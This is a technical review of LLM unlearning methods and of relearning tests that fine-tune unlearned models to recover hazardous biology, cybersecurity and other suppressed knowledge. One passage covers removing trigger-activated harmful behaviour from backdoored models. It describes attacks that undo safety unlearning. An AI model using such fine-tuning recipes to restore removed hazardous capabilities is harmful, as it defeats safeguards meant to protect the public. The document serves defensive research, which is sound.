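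The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}$ mattered a great deal. When the objective was simply to raise the attacker's loss, the model learned to make that loss explode in the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered. Rewarding high entropy, meaning predictions spread evenly over all tokens, eventually blocked the attacker at every step.

On the biology part of WMDP, TAR's average score after 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack was 35.2%, compared with 64.9% for RMU and 70.5% for the original model. But TAR also reduced accuracy on unrelated academic subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%, and its training needed eight 80-gigabyte GPUs.

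An ablation raises some doubt about whether TAR removes the knowledge. Without the initial unlearning step, the model scored 47.3% before the attacks and 35.5% after, so fine-tuning on hazardous text lowered its score. Tamirisa and colleagues also found that whenever TAR kept the hazardous score low after an attack, general accuracy was also low. Some of TAR's protection therefore seems to come from the model breaking when someone fine-tunes it, which is useful against an attacker but is different from removing the knowledge.

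### The MUDMAN loop

TAR runs a new attack before each update to the main model. In MUDMAN, Sondej and colleagues merge the two loops and keep one adversary going across many updates. They train it to reactivate circuits that earlier updates may have made dormant. Each round goes as follows:

1. If the adversary is due for replacement, fork a new one by copying the main model's current weights.
2. Compute the gradient on a batch of retain text, add it to a running average, and use that average to lower the main model's retain loss.
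3. Train the adversary for one step on a batch of forget text, so that it gets better at predicting it.
4. Compute the unlearning gradient from the adversary on the same batch.
5. Divide this gradient by its overall size.
6. Set to zero every entry whose sign differs from that of the running average.
7. Apply what is left to the main model.

If $g$ is the unlearning gradient from the adversary, $r$ the running average of retain gradients and $\alpha$ the learning rate, steps 5 to 7 change each weight $\theta_i$ of the main model by

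$$\theta_i\;\leftarrow\;\theta_i-\alpha\,\frac{g_i}{\lVert g\rVert}\;\mathbf{1}\big[\operatorname{sign}(g_i)=\operatorname{sign}(r_i)\big]$$

The last factor is 1 when the signs agree and 0 when they don't. For example, if three weights have unlearning gradients of 6, −3 and 2, the overall size of the gradient is $\sqrt{36+9+4}=7$. If all three running averages are positive, the mask blocks the update to the second weight. With a learning rate of 0.07, the first weight falls by 0.06 and the third by 0.02. To a first approximation, each permitted change also lowers the retain loss on the harmless text, because lowering a weight with a positive retain gradient reduces that loss.

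The adversary and the main model drift apart between forks because neither receives the other's updates. A LoRA adversary would partly avoid this because it is built on the main model's weights and changes with them. When Sondej and colleagues tried one in place of the full copy, it was sometimes competitive but usually did worse, and they suggest using it when memory is limited. Several LoRA adversaries did no better than one for the same amount of computation, perhaps because each had to learn much the same thing.

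This is the closest available comparison between an adapter and a full copy, but it applies to a long loop like MUDMAN's, not to RepSelect's single update.

### Perturbing the activations

An adversary can also leave the weights alone and change the activations. Yuan, Jin and colleagues, in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, call their version latent adversarial unlearning. They reason that any prompt which recovers forgotten knowledge must do so by shifting the model's activations, so they search for such shifts directly:

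$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\kappa}\mathcal{L}\big(\pi_{\theta_2}(\pi_{\theta_1}(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The layers before the perturbation, $\pi_{\theta_1}$, turn the prompt $x$ into activations. The adversary adds a vector $\delta$ of length at most $\kappa$ to these activations, and the remaining layers, $\pi_{\theta_2}$, produce a prediction. $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly that prediction matches the forgotten answer $y$. The paper calls $\mathcal{L}$ a negative cross-entropy, but the formula works only if it is the ordinary prediction loss. The inner minimisation is elicitation, because it is a search for the $\delta$ that best restores the answer. The outer maximisation is unlearning with that $\delta$ in place.

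For each batch, Yuan and colleagues start with a new $\delta$ at the fourth layer and optimize it for six gradient steps with the weights frozen. They then freeze $\delta$ and update the weights, adding a separate term for the retain set if they use one.

The limit $\kappa$ restricts the size of the adversary's vector. A large enough vector could force the model to produce the answer even if the knowledge was not in its weights, much as a dictionary in the prompt would let it translate words it had never learned. Unlearning would then train the model to resist that vector and might leave the knowledge intact.

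Adding the perturbations to NPO made the model forget far more in a test on facts about real people. With a term holding the model's predictions on retained text steady, Llama-3-8B's score on the facts to be forgotten fell from 76.9 to 45.4 under NPO alone and to 19.5 with the perturbations. But its score on related facts it should have kept fell too, from 87.6 to 77.6 under NPO alone and to 69.4 with the perturbations. In both cases, the model lost about 3.2 points on the facts to be forgotten for each point on the related ones. The perturbations therefore increased forgetting without making it more selective, and a longer NPO run might have given much the same result.

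Yuan and colleagues also found that a small random vector improved on ordinary unlearning, even without optimisation. Some of the benefit must therefore come from training under noise rather than from eliciting the knowledge. Optimising the vector helped, but too many steps made the result worse.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea more widely. Earlier latent adversarial training perturbed the model only to push it away from good behaviour, while this paper's targeted version pulls it towards a particular unwanted output. The targeted version usually perturbs four evenly spaced layers at once, with a separate limit for each.

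Sheshadri and colleagues' most relevant experiment for dormant capabilities used five models that other researchers had trained to behave harmfully when the prompt contained a secret trigger. They tried to remove this behaviour without knowing the trigger. For one model, the average safety rating of its answers to prompts with the trigger was −10.1. DPO alone raised this to −4.3, and DPO with perturbed activations raised it to 2.5. The adversary that perturbed the activations used only examples of harmful text, but the training still made answers to prompts with the trigger safer, even though the trigger never appeared in training.

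Their results on hazardous knowledge were weaker. They attacked unlearned models by fine-tuning them on the same two examples for up to 20 steps. On average, the attack recovered 74.7% of the WMDP score lost to ordinary unlearning and 59.9% of the score lost to unlearning with perturbed activations. RMU's biology score after the attack was 50.3% without the perturbations and 43.0% with them. That difference could be due to chance, since there were only three runs of each and the standard errors were about 6 and 7 points.

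### Perturbing the weights for one step

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, replace the trained adversary with sharpness-aware minimisation, a technique that looks for weights where small changes do little harm. If $\ell_f$ is the unlearning loss, which is low when the model has forgotten, the most damaging small change to the weights is approximately

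$$\delta=\rho\,\frac{\nabla\ell_f(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\rVert}$$

where $\rho$ sets its size. The method shifts the weights by $\delta$, computes the unlearning gradient there, and applies it to the unshifted weights. In effect, this simulates a relearning attack that lasts for one step. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, NPO with this addition resisted relearning as well as TAR did and ran far faster.

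A single step may be too little to activate a dormant capability, though. The method computes $\delta$ from the current model, so in the one-neuron example with $z=-2$, the gradients on the neuron are zero and $\delta$ leaves it switched off. An adapter or a copy trains for many steps, so changes in earlier layers have more chance to switch the neuron on.

### Subtracting a harmful adapter

Ilharco and colleagues took a more direct approach in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). They fine-tuned a model to behave badly, recorded how its weights changed, and moved the original weights the opposite way:

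$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_0-\lambda\,(\theta_{\text{bad}}-\theta_0)$$

With GPT-2 Large, this reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% and barely affected the model's predictions on Wikipedia text. Subtracting a random change in the weights had little effect.

The same operation works with LoRA, and *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) lists it among unlearning methods. A researcher trains an adapter on the forget set and reverses the sign of its correction $BA$. Only one of the two matrices should change sign, because $(-B)(-A)=BA$. In *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations* (2023), a Llama model that had insulted the user on request declined to do so after the researchers negated a toxic adapter. Such a refusal shows that the model's behaviour changed, but it is little evidence of what is left in the weights.

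Subtraction and RepSelect both begin by training an adapter on unwanted text, so it is easy to confuse them. The difference is clearest if the harmful model comes from $T$ steps of plain gradient descent on all the weights, with learning rate $\eta$. Undoing and reversing those steps gives

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_0+\lambda\eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the prediction loss on the harmful text and $\theta_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps. After one step, the sum contains only the gradient at $\theta_0$, so subtraction is the same as gradient ascent on the unelicited model. With more steps, it adds up gradients from the whole path, including the early part where the capability was still dormant. RepSelect uses only gradients computed at the end of that path, with the capability showing, and the adapter's own weights never enter the update.

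Suppose fine-tuning raises $z$ from −2 to 2 for the neuron in the earlier example and leaves the output weight $v$ at 1.5. Subtracting that change with $\lambda=1$ moves $z$ to −6. This makes the neuron harder to switch on, but if an attacker brings $z$ back to 2, the neuron outputs 3.0 as before, compared with 1.0 after unlearning with elicitation. Subtraction would change $v$ only to the extent that the harmful fine-tuning had changed it.

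Subtraction also removes anything else the adapter learned, such as grammar or the ability to follow instructions. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that plain subtraction couldn't remove toxicity from Llama-2-7B without harming other abilities. Comparing the weight change from toxic fine-tuning with those from seven unrelated fine-tuned models, and subtracting only what was unique to it, worked better. *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (2023) likewise isolates the unwanted part of a harmful adapter and subtracts only that part. *MAAT* (2026) subtracts only the half of the adapter's rank dimensions most related to the forget set, then trains the model further to repair the damage.

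These refinements address the same problem as RepSelect's damping, but they still rely on the assumption that reversing a weight change reverses its effect. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that networks are highly nonlinear, so adding and subtracting weight changes can have effects that don't follow simple arithmetic.

### Unlearning one part at a time

*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) splits the forget set into parts, say A, B and C, and unlearns them in stages without using an adversary. It first unlearns A while training the model to keep B and C, then unlearns A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearns all three. This is meant to teach the model several separate ways of suppressing the material, so that an attacker who has only some of it cannot undo them all at once.

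After RMU unlearning on WMDP, relearning B restored C but restored A much less. Protection therefore depends on which part the attacker has. Qian and colleagues also describe the result as a set of inhibitors, so the method may hide the knowledge more thoroughly without erasing it.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it changes to bring out the capability | How long the adversary lasts | Memory for the adversary | Attack it anticipates |
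|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepSelect | Adds an adapter to the weights | One pass over the forget set, then one update | A small adapter | Fine-tuning |
| Self-destructing models | Fine-tunes the weights | Up to 16 steps, restarted each round | Records of the inner steps | Fine-tuning on a known task |
| TAR | Fine-tunes the weights | 64 steps, restarted each round | A second set of weights and the attacker's optimiser | Fine-tuning with recipes like those it simulates |
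| MUDMAN | Fine-tunes a copy of selected weights | Many rounds, until the next fork | A copy of the selected weights | Fine-tuning |
| Latent adversarial training and unlearning | Adds vectors to activations | One batch | A vector per token at each chosen layer | Jailbreaks and unknown triggers, and to some extent fine-tuning |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | Shifts the weights | One step | One shift for each weight | Brief fine-tuning |
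| Subtraction | Trains a harmful adapter or model | Until the researcher subtracts it | An adapter or a second model | None in particular |

A method with a small adversary can still store as many extra values as one with a large adversary. MUDMAN stores the adversary's weights, the unlearning gradients and the running averages, but only for the first matrix in each MLP layer (the gate matrix, in recent models). On Llama-3.1-8B, these would be three sets of roughly 1.9 billion values, adding about 5.6 billion to the model. RepSelect's adapter has only 14 million values, but the method also stores a gradient for all three MLP matrices in every layer, which again adds about 5.6 billion. The adapter mainly saves computation, because RepSelect trains it once, while MUDMAN has to train its adversary in every round.

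## Does eliciting first make unlearning last?

In the most direct experiments so far, eliciting first made unlearning harder to reverse for unwanted tendencies and for facts about real people, but not for hazardous biology or cybersecurity. These experiments compared RepSelect with and without its temporary adapter.

### The RepSelect experiments

Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with gradient difference, NPO, RMU, SimNPO and UNDIAL on three open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has 15.7 billion parameters but uses 2.4 billion of them at a time. They tried to remove five things from each model, one at a time: hazardous biology, hazardous cybersecurity, facts about ten famous people, abusive responses about animals, and sycophancy. The facts about people came from RWKU, a benchmark of what models learned about real individuals in pretraining.

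Every method had the same limit on disruption, a KL divergence of 0.01 on 128 Wikipedia passages. The researchers then fine-tuned each unlearned model for ten epochs on the relearning set and recorded the highest score it reached. The score is the average per-token probability that the model gives to the unwanted answers on held-out examples. For each combination of method, model and dataset, an automatic search tried 30 settings to find the one with the lowest score after relearning.

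RepSelect reduced this score 4 to 40 times as much as the best existing method did, with a median of about 10. On hazardous biology, for example, the original Llama model scored 16.8% after relearning, the NPO model 14.8%, and the RepSelect model 3.8%. NPO thus lowered the score by 2 percentage points and RepSelect by 13, or 6.5 times as much. The multiples are large partly because the existing methods lowered the score very little within the limit.

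When Sondej and colleagues loosened the limit on KL divergence to 0.3, every existing method still left a score above 11%, while RepSelect's fell to 0.5%. But at that limit, the RepSelect model's accuracy on MMLU was 49.4%, compared with 71.3% for the original model. With a limit of 0.03 or less, its accuracy stayed within about 3 percentage points of the original.

They also checked what the biology model wrote when given only the question. After relearning, the original model's answers contained on average 28.3% of the words in the correct answer, compared with 25.2% for the best existing method and 16.9% for RepSelect.

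### Small reductions per token add up

The reductions were smaller for abusive responses than for hazardous biology, but a small reduction per token can have a large effect on a whole answer. If unlearning multiplies the probability of each token by $r$, it multiplies the probability of an answer of $n$ tokens by $r^n$. For a 10% reduction per token and a 50-token answer, Sondej and colleagues calculate

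$$0.9^{50}\approx0.005$$

so that answer becomes about 200 times less likely.

This calculation applies only to one exact wording, which was unlikely even before unlearning. Llama initially gave the held-out abusive responses an average probability of 15.6% per token. At that rate, the chance of producing a particular 50-token response word for word is about one in $10^{40}$. Someone who wants abusive text would accept any of a huge number of responses, so the compounding measures real protection only if unlearning makes all of them less likely in the same way. If the model has merely learned to put the same content into other words, the calculation exaggerates the benefit.

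### What removing the adapter changed

To measure what elicitation contributes, Sondej and colleagues repeated the RepSelect searches without the adapter. Removing it made no difference on the two WMDP datasets, but reduced RepSelect's gain by 14% to 66% on sycophancy, animal abuse and facts about people.

To illustrate that range with invented numbers, suppose the original model scores 15% after relearning and full RepSelect lowers this to 5%, a 10-point improvement. Losing 14% of that improvement would raise the score to 6.4%, and losing 66% would raise it to 11.6%. The adapter's contribution could therefore be anything from a small part of the improvement to most of it.

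The smaller differences are less certain because the researchers report the average of the ten best trials out of 30, ranked by the same held-out score that they report. This makes every method look better than it would in ordinary use, and it may favour methods whose results vary a lot from trial to trial. When they used the median trial instead, most existing methods hardly unlearned anything and RepSelect kept most of its advantage. That is good evidence for RepSelect as a whole, but the adapter accounts for a smaller difference, which is less certain. The adapter also adds a second setting to tune, which gives the search more chances of a lucky result but means the 30 trials have more combinations of settings to cover.

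Sondej and colleagues attribute the pattern to the models' default behavior. The models already display their WMDP knowledge, so an adapter has little to elicit. Their harmful tendencies are mostly suppressed, so an update computed without elicitation cannot target them accurately.

The evidence for eliciting first is therefore strongest for tendencies and weakest for the hazardous knowledge that motivates most safety unlearning. A developer who wants to remove virology from a model that answers virology questions readily has no experimental evidence that an adapter would help. In *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, however, the MUDMAN team wrote that dangerous knowledge was not their main reason for working on unlearning, and that the "holy grail" would be to remove tendencies such as deceptiveness.

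The WMDP result may not carry over to a model whose knowledge is hidden, though. If safety training or a failed attempt at unlearning has made knowledge of hazardous biology dormant, the researchers' explanation implies that the adapter will help too, but they did not test this.

### Is the difference really between knowledge and tendencies?

The facts about people don't fit the explanation well. Removing the adapter made unlearning less durable on these facts too, even though they are knowledge and the model should be able to show it easily by filling in a blank in a plain sentence. The adapter also shifted the gradient for hazardous biology as much as it did for sycophancy.

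The datasets differ in another way that could produce the same pattern:

| Dataset | Kind of target | How the test relates to the forget set | Effect of removing the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology and cybersecurity | Knowledge | The forget set states each tested fact in three wordings | None |
| Facts about people | Knowledge | The forget set has passages about the same people | Less durable |
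| Sycophancy | Tendency | The test uses new prompts and responses | Less durable |
| Animal abuse | Tendency | The test uses new prompts and responses | Less durable |

For WMDP, the researchers excluded the tested facts from the relearning set but not from the forget set, so the update only had to remove sentences it had been computed on. For the two tendencies, it had to affect responses outside the forget set. The adapter may therefore help unlearning generalise beyond the forget set, whether or not the target was dormant. Scoring the WMDP models on hazardous facts that the forget set leaves out would help to separate the two explanations.

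The adapter might also be compensating for a filter that works poorly for tendencies. Sondej and Yang warned of this problem with CIR, which filters out common representations. This works for a rare fact about a virus, but the representations behind power-seeking or deception often occur in all kinds of text, so the filter may remove part of what unlearning is meant to target. The same could happen in RepSelect's main version, where the adapter also influences which directions the filter damps.

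The adapter may add less to the recommended version of RepSelect, which takes its directions from the retain set. With the adapter switched off, this version outperformed the same damping with forget-set directions on exactly the three datasets where the adapter helps. Retain-set directions and the adapter may therefore fix much the same weakness.

Other evidence does suggest that tendencies and knowledge need different treatment. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, tried to remove both dangerous knowledge and toxic language from four models of seven to eight billion parameters. An RMU-based objective designed for knowledge reduced toxicity by only 2–3%, while one designed for toxicity reduced it by 6–24%.

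The toxicity objective acts on several layers. Atil and colleagues trained a simple classifier at each layer to find the direction in the activations that best separates toxic from harmless text, and then trained the model so that its activations had no component along that direction. The directions varied with depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, most pairs from different layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5, so removing a single direction throughout the network would miss much of the tendency toward toxicity. Changing one or two layers had little effect on toxicity, while changing groups of three or more usually reduced it further.

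However, Atil and colleagues did not retrain their models to see whether the toxicity came back. This is a serious gap for tendencies, because relearning completely reversed the standard methods' success on animal abuse in the RepSelect experiments. The Atil study supports using different objectives for different targets, but it gives no evidence about which results last.

Unlearning a tendency may take fewer examples than unlearning knowledge. In an earlier version of the RepSelect experiments, ten examples of animal abuse produced more than half of the maximum improvement, and 90 produced all of it. Knowledge has to be listed fact by fact. Sondej and Yang estimate that making a model safe in biology and cybersecurity would mean unlearning orders of magnitude more facts than WMDP contains. The public collections of hazardous text also consist mostly of harmless material.

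### MUDMAN's results point the other way

MUDMAN elicits the capability with a retrained copy of the model instead of an adapter. Sondej and colleagues tested it by unlearning Python and hazardous biology in models of 14 million, 135 million and one billion parameters. They ran hundreds of trials for each version of the method.

MUDMAN outperformed TAR by 40%, but this is almost no evidence about elicitation, because both methods compute their updates on a model that has relearned the forget set. Most of the gain came from masking out weight changes that would raise the retain loss. The researchers also ran TAR without its initial unlearning step, to compare the core of each method.

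They then removed MUDMAN's components one at a time. Masking made a large difference in every set-up. Computing the gradient on a retrained copy helped in most set-ups, and where leaving it out seemed to improve the result, the difference was not significant. Rescaling the gradients had similarly mixed results, although in one test on the smallest model it raised the post-relearning loss on Python from 4.80 to 8.51.

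The copy clearly helped on the biology part of WMDP but not on cruelty. RepSelect's adapter, by contrast, made no difference on biology. Both projects took their cruelty examples from the same dataset of responses about animal abuse.

| Form of elicitation | Hazardous biology | Animal abuse |
|---|---|---|
| MUDMAN's retrained copy | Helped | Did not help |
| RepSelect's temporary adapter | Made no difference | Helped |

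The number of updates could explain the biology column. On WMDP, MUDMAN had enough computation for roughly 100 rounds of unlearning. Early rounds may have made the knowledge dormant, and the copy would then have reactivated it for later ones. RepSelect changes the weights only once, so no earlier update could have made the knowledge dormant. If so, knowledge that the model shows by default needs elicitation during a long series of updates but not before a single one.

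The results on cruelty are harder to reconcile. If the tendency was dormant from the start, both forms of elicitation should have helped. The MUDMAN models were much smaller and may have had a weaker tendency toward cruelty, leaving less to suppress. Most versions in that experiment also used a loss poorly suited to the task. It lowers only the model's raw score for the unwanted token, and replacing it with ordinary cross-entropy improved the result more than any other change. That loss could have hidden a benefit from the copy.

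MUDMAN's relearning tests were also fairly short. A commenter on *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]* asked for curves of the score during relearning, to see how much of the apparent durability came from stopping the attack too soon. RepSelect's tests address this concern better because they run for ten epochs and use the attacker's best result.

### Evidence from other groups

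The closest thing to an independent replication concerns the filter and not the adapter. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B, without any elicitation. They paired it with a loss that pushes the output of the MLP layers away from its original direction. After unlearning, they retrained the model on 80% of the questions and scored it on the rest:

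| Accuracy on WMDP | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0% | 57.6% |
| Loss alone, after relearning | 58.8% | 55.8% |
| Loss with CIR, after relearning | 29.7% | 37.2% |
| Loss with CIR and their own addition, after relearning | 26.4% | 31.6% |

Their addition to CIR keeps the strongest directions out of the loss as well as the gradient. Removing the same number of random directions instead gave scores of 29.7% and 37.6%, almost the same as CIR without the addition, so the choice of directions mattered. The biology score of 26.4% is close to chance.

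These results are evidence that selective updates can make the unlearning of hazardous knowledge durable without elicitation. But CIR does not work equally well with every loss. When Xiao and colleagues paired it with RMU, the biology score after relearning was 47.6%, hardly better than the 49.8% for RMU alone. The exact scores also depend on the settings. Removing two directions instead of four in their own method raised the biology score from 24.3% to 36.7%.

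Sharpness-aware minimisation, a very brief form of elicitation, did not help with hazardous biology either. In the RepSelect paper, Sondej and colleagues combined it with NPO, and the score after relearning was 15.6%, slightly worse than the 14.8% for NPO alone. They used the settings they had tuned for NPO, so the combination might have done better with its own. Xiao and colleagues tested the same technique on several losses and found small, inconsistent improvements that often came with reduced general ability.

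Henderson and colleagues' work on self-destructing models and Sheshadri and colleagues' work on perturbed activations give some independent support for eliciting during unlearning. But the first used a tiny model, the second found differences on WMDP that were small relative to the noise, and neither method resembles using an adapter to elicit a capability once and then removing it.

How long "durable" unlearning would last is also unclear. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) compares several methods from the same starting WMDP accuracy, about 40%, so that none has an advantage from having forgotten more. Models unlearned with the paper's own method, LOCUS, generally regained accuracy more slowly than the others when fine-tuned on the hazardous subject. Their accuracy still rose substantially with more training, and the paper describes the recovery as "delayed rather than prevented".

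Filip Sondej and Yushi Yang co-wrote MUDMAN, CIR and RepSelect, and all published comparisons of RepSelect with and without its adapter come from their group. No outside group appears to have repeated that comparison, on these models or larger ones.

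## How does fine-tuning test whether unlearning worked?

A relearning test can show that unlearning hid knowledge without removing it. If fine-tuning a model on some of the material it was meant to unlearn lets it answer questions about the rest, those answers must still have been in its weights. A low score before fine-tuning is much weaker evidence about whether the knowledge remains, partly because of the floor effect. Most unlearning methods tested this way leave most of the knowledge in place.

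### How to run a relearning test

1. Divide the removed material into a relearning set and held-out questions. Nobody should be able to work out the held-out answers from the relearning set, so different wordings of the same fact must stay on the same side.
2. Set a limit on disruption, and compare unlearning methods only within that limit.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model with several recipes. These should include LoRA and full fine-tuning, a wide range of learning rates, and more than one kind of text.
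4. Score the model on the held-out questions at regular intervals, and report the worst checkpoint, meaning the one at which the most knowledge has come back.
5. Put the original model through the same fine-tuning, and do the same with a control, which is a model that never learned the material.

Testing requires several fine-tuning recipes because a defence may stop one attack and fail against a slightly different one. RepNoise adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful text to make harmful fine-tuning harder. But Deeb and Roger (2024) searched widely over learning rates and training lengths in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* and recovered as much from a RepNoise model as they got by fine-tuning the original. The training text need not be hazardous. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) found in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning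 for AI Safety* that fine-tuning on only ten texts from the retain set raised an RMU model's WMDP biology score from 29.9% to 61.6%, close to the 64.4% it had before unlearning.

An attacker would keep whichever version of the model worked best, so the evaluator should report the best version's score. But picking the highest of many noisy scores inflates the result. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates and scored the model after each of six epochs, which gives 36 scores. If a model guesses on 157 four-option questions, its score has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the best of 36 scores could easily be several points above the expected 25%. The evaluator should run the same search on the original model and the control so that all three results have a similar bias.

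Evaluators should also read some of the recovered answers and keep measuring general ability during fine-tuning. According to *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a LessWrong post, fine-tuning on school mathematics problems raised the WMDP scores of five out of six unlearned models. Yet only 40–47% of the recovered answers looked genuine, and the rest had contradictory reasoning or garbled text. The model unlearned with gradient difference also improved on MMLU, so fine-tuning may have repaired general damage to that model rather than restored hazardous knowledge.

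### Training on some facts and asking about others

Earlier relearning tests often measured how many fine-tuning steps or examples a model needed to regain its score. Deeb and Roger object that these counts have no reliable baseline, since it is impossible to tell whether 50 steps uncovered the knowledge or taught it again. Some defences also work by slowing down fine-tuning, which raises the count without removing any knowledge.

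Their own design avoids the problem by using facts that are independent of one another. One dataset lists major twentieth-century events and their years. Knowing the year of one event is almost no help with the exact year of another. They first make the model unlearn all the facts, then split the facts at random into a training part $T$ and a test part $V$, fine-tune the model on $T$, and test it on $V$. They call this attack retraining on T.

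$T$ neither contains the answers about $V$ nor gives any way to infer them, so correct answers about $V$ must come from information already in the weights. The attack can recover this information because the developer unlearned $T$ and $V$ together. If unlearning trained the model to suppress such facts in general, fine-tuning it to answer questions about $T$ should weaken that suppression for $V$ as well.

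Deeb and Roger also give a formal definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the correct answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights after ordinary training, and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has fully removed the answer if

$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big)=0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In their example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949, and the training data had reflected this, the weights after successful unlearning should not be predictably different. Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, but high accuracy on $V$ after fine-tuning shows that it is well above zero.

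They ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, using three sets of facts that the model had learned in pretraining: the historical events, questions from MMLU, and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. The standard WMDP was unsuitable because some of its questions rely on the same piece of information and others test skills rather than facts. They split each set into five parts of 157 questions, using four for fine-tuning and one for testing. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences but fine-tuned and tested with multiple-choice questions, because unlearning should remove a fact however it is asked about.

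The three unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on randomly chosen wrong answers. Deeb and Roger allowed accuracy on the retain questions to fall by at most 5%. They measured the recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on $V$ after fine-tuning divided by the original model's accuracy on $V$ after the same fine-tuning. The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three sets.

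Allowing unlearning to do more damage to other abilities did not help much. When RMU was strengthened on the historical events until accuracy on the retain material dropped to 25%, fine-tuning still restored most of the forgotten years. The need to protect other abilities therefore doesn't explain why these methods left the facts in place.

Results differed on a fourth dataset, which paired invented names with random birth years that the researchers first had to teach the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was again high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. This supports the suspicion that recently trained facts are easier to remove, so tests on invented facts, such as Chen and colleagues' test on invented authors, can make an unlearning method look more durable than it is.

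Fine-tuning may recover little simply because the attack is weak, so Deeb and Roger tested it on a model they knew still had the knowledge. They taught a model the invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly. Then they froze those layers, so the knowledge stayed intact, and unlearned by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, while accuracy on other birthdays they wanted to keep was 82%. Fine-tuning on some of the forgotten birthdays quickly brought accuracy on the rest of the forgotten ones back to 83%.

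The test is still better at proving that unlearning failed than that it worked. If each fact were hidden in the model in a different way and place, recovering the facts in $T$ might not recover those in $V$, and the evaluator would mistake hidden facts for removed ones. The design also does not suit skills such as programming, because the problems cannot be split into two independent sets.

### The share that is still recoverable

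For skills, and for facts that are not fully independent, the evaluator needs to know how much of the score comes from the fine-tuning itself. The control measures this. If $a_{\text{unlearned}}$, $a_{\text{original}}$ and $a_{\text{control}}$ are the three models' scores on the held-out questions, all after the same fine-tuning, then the share of the capability that an attacker can still recover is

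$$S=\frac{a_{\text{unlearned}}-a_{\text{control}}}{a_{\text{original}}-a_{\text{control}}}$$

The denominator is the advantage the original model gets from having learned the material, and the numerator is how much of that advantage the unlearned model kept.

In the invented Python example, the original model solved 60% of the held-out problems after fine-tuning and the unlearned model solved 55%. Suppose that a control trained on other programming languages, but never on Python, solves 35% after the same fine-tuning. Then

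$$S=\frac{55-35}{60-35}=\frac{20}{25}=80\%$$

Unlearning removed a fifth of what the original model owed to its Python training, and an attacker could recover the rest.

Deeb and Roger's recovery rate for the same model would be $55/60$, or 92%. It is higher than the recoverable share because it also counts what the model learned from fine-tuning. Even a model that had lost all its knowledge of Python would have a recovery rate of $35/60$, or 58%. For independent facts, the correction is smaller and doesn't change the conclusion. If the original model scored 60% and the control 25%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a recoverable share of about 79%.

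The correction makes more difference when little knowledge is left. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a Llama model that had never seen the invented birthdays, and it reached at most 31.2% accuracy. Gradient difference had a recovery rate below 35% on this dataset. Even if the original model had answered every question correctly after fine-tuning, the recoverable share would be at most $(35-31.2)/(100-31.2)$, or about 6%. Unlearning had therefore removed nearly all of the knowledge, despite a recovery rate of about a third.

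Sampling error in the share can be large because the formula divides one difference by another. With 100 held-out questions and independent errors, the 80% in the Python example has a standard error of about 26 percentage points. With WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, this falls to about 7 points. Giving all three models the same questions usually reduces the error further, since they tend to get the same ones wrong.

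A share below zero would mean that the unlearned model learned less from the fine-tuning than a model never trained on the subject. That suggests damage that interferes with training in general. This may have happened in Tamirisa and colleagues' experiment, where fine-tuning on hazardous text lowered the model's score.

### Where the control comes from

Without a control, a strong relearning attack can make successful unlearning look like a failure. Feng, Xu and colleagues argue in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some published evaluations add substantial new information to the model, which casts doubt on the conclusion that the unlearning was shallow.

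Yoon and colleagues would judge relearning tests against an ideal control, a model retrained from scratch without the data to be forgotten. If brief fine-tuning restores a capability in the unlearned model but not in the retrained one, the forgotten data still influences the unlearned model. If both models regain the capability equally, the test gives no evidence that unlearning left behind anything it should have removed.

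They concede that retraining a frontier model is often too expensive, and that developers may lack the original data or computing power. In that case, they would accept the best available substitute, provided researchers state what it does and doesn't approximate. One option is to retrain a smaller model. If the unwanted material entered late in training, developers can repeat only that stage, or use a checkpoint saved before it.

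Besides being expensive, retraining may not produce a suitable control for dangerous knowledge, because a model retrained without one collection of hazardous texts may learn the same facts from others. Yoon and colleagues would count an unlearned model that still knew those facts as a success, since it matches the retrained one, but a developer trying to prevent misuse would not. That developer needs a control that hasn't learned the facts from any source.

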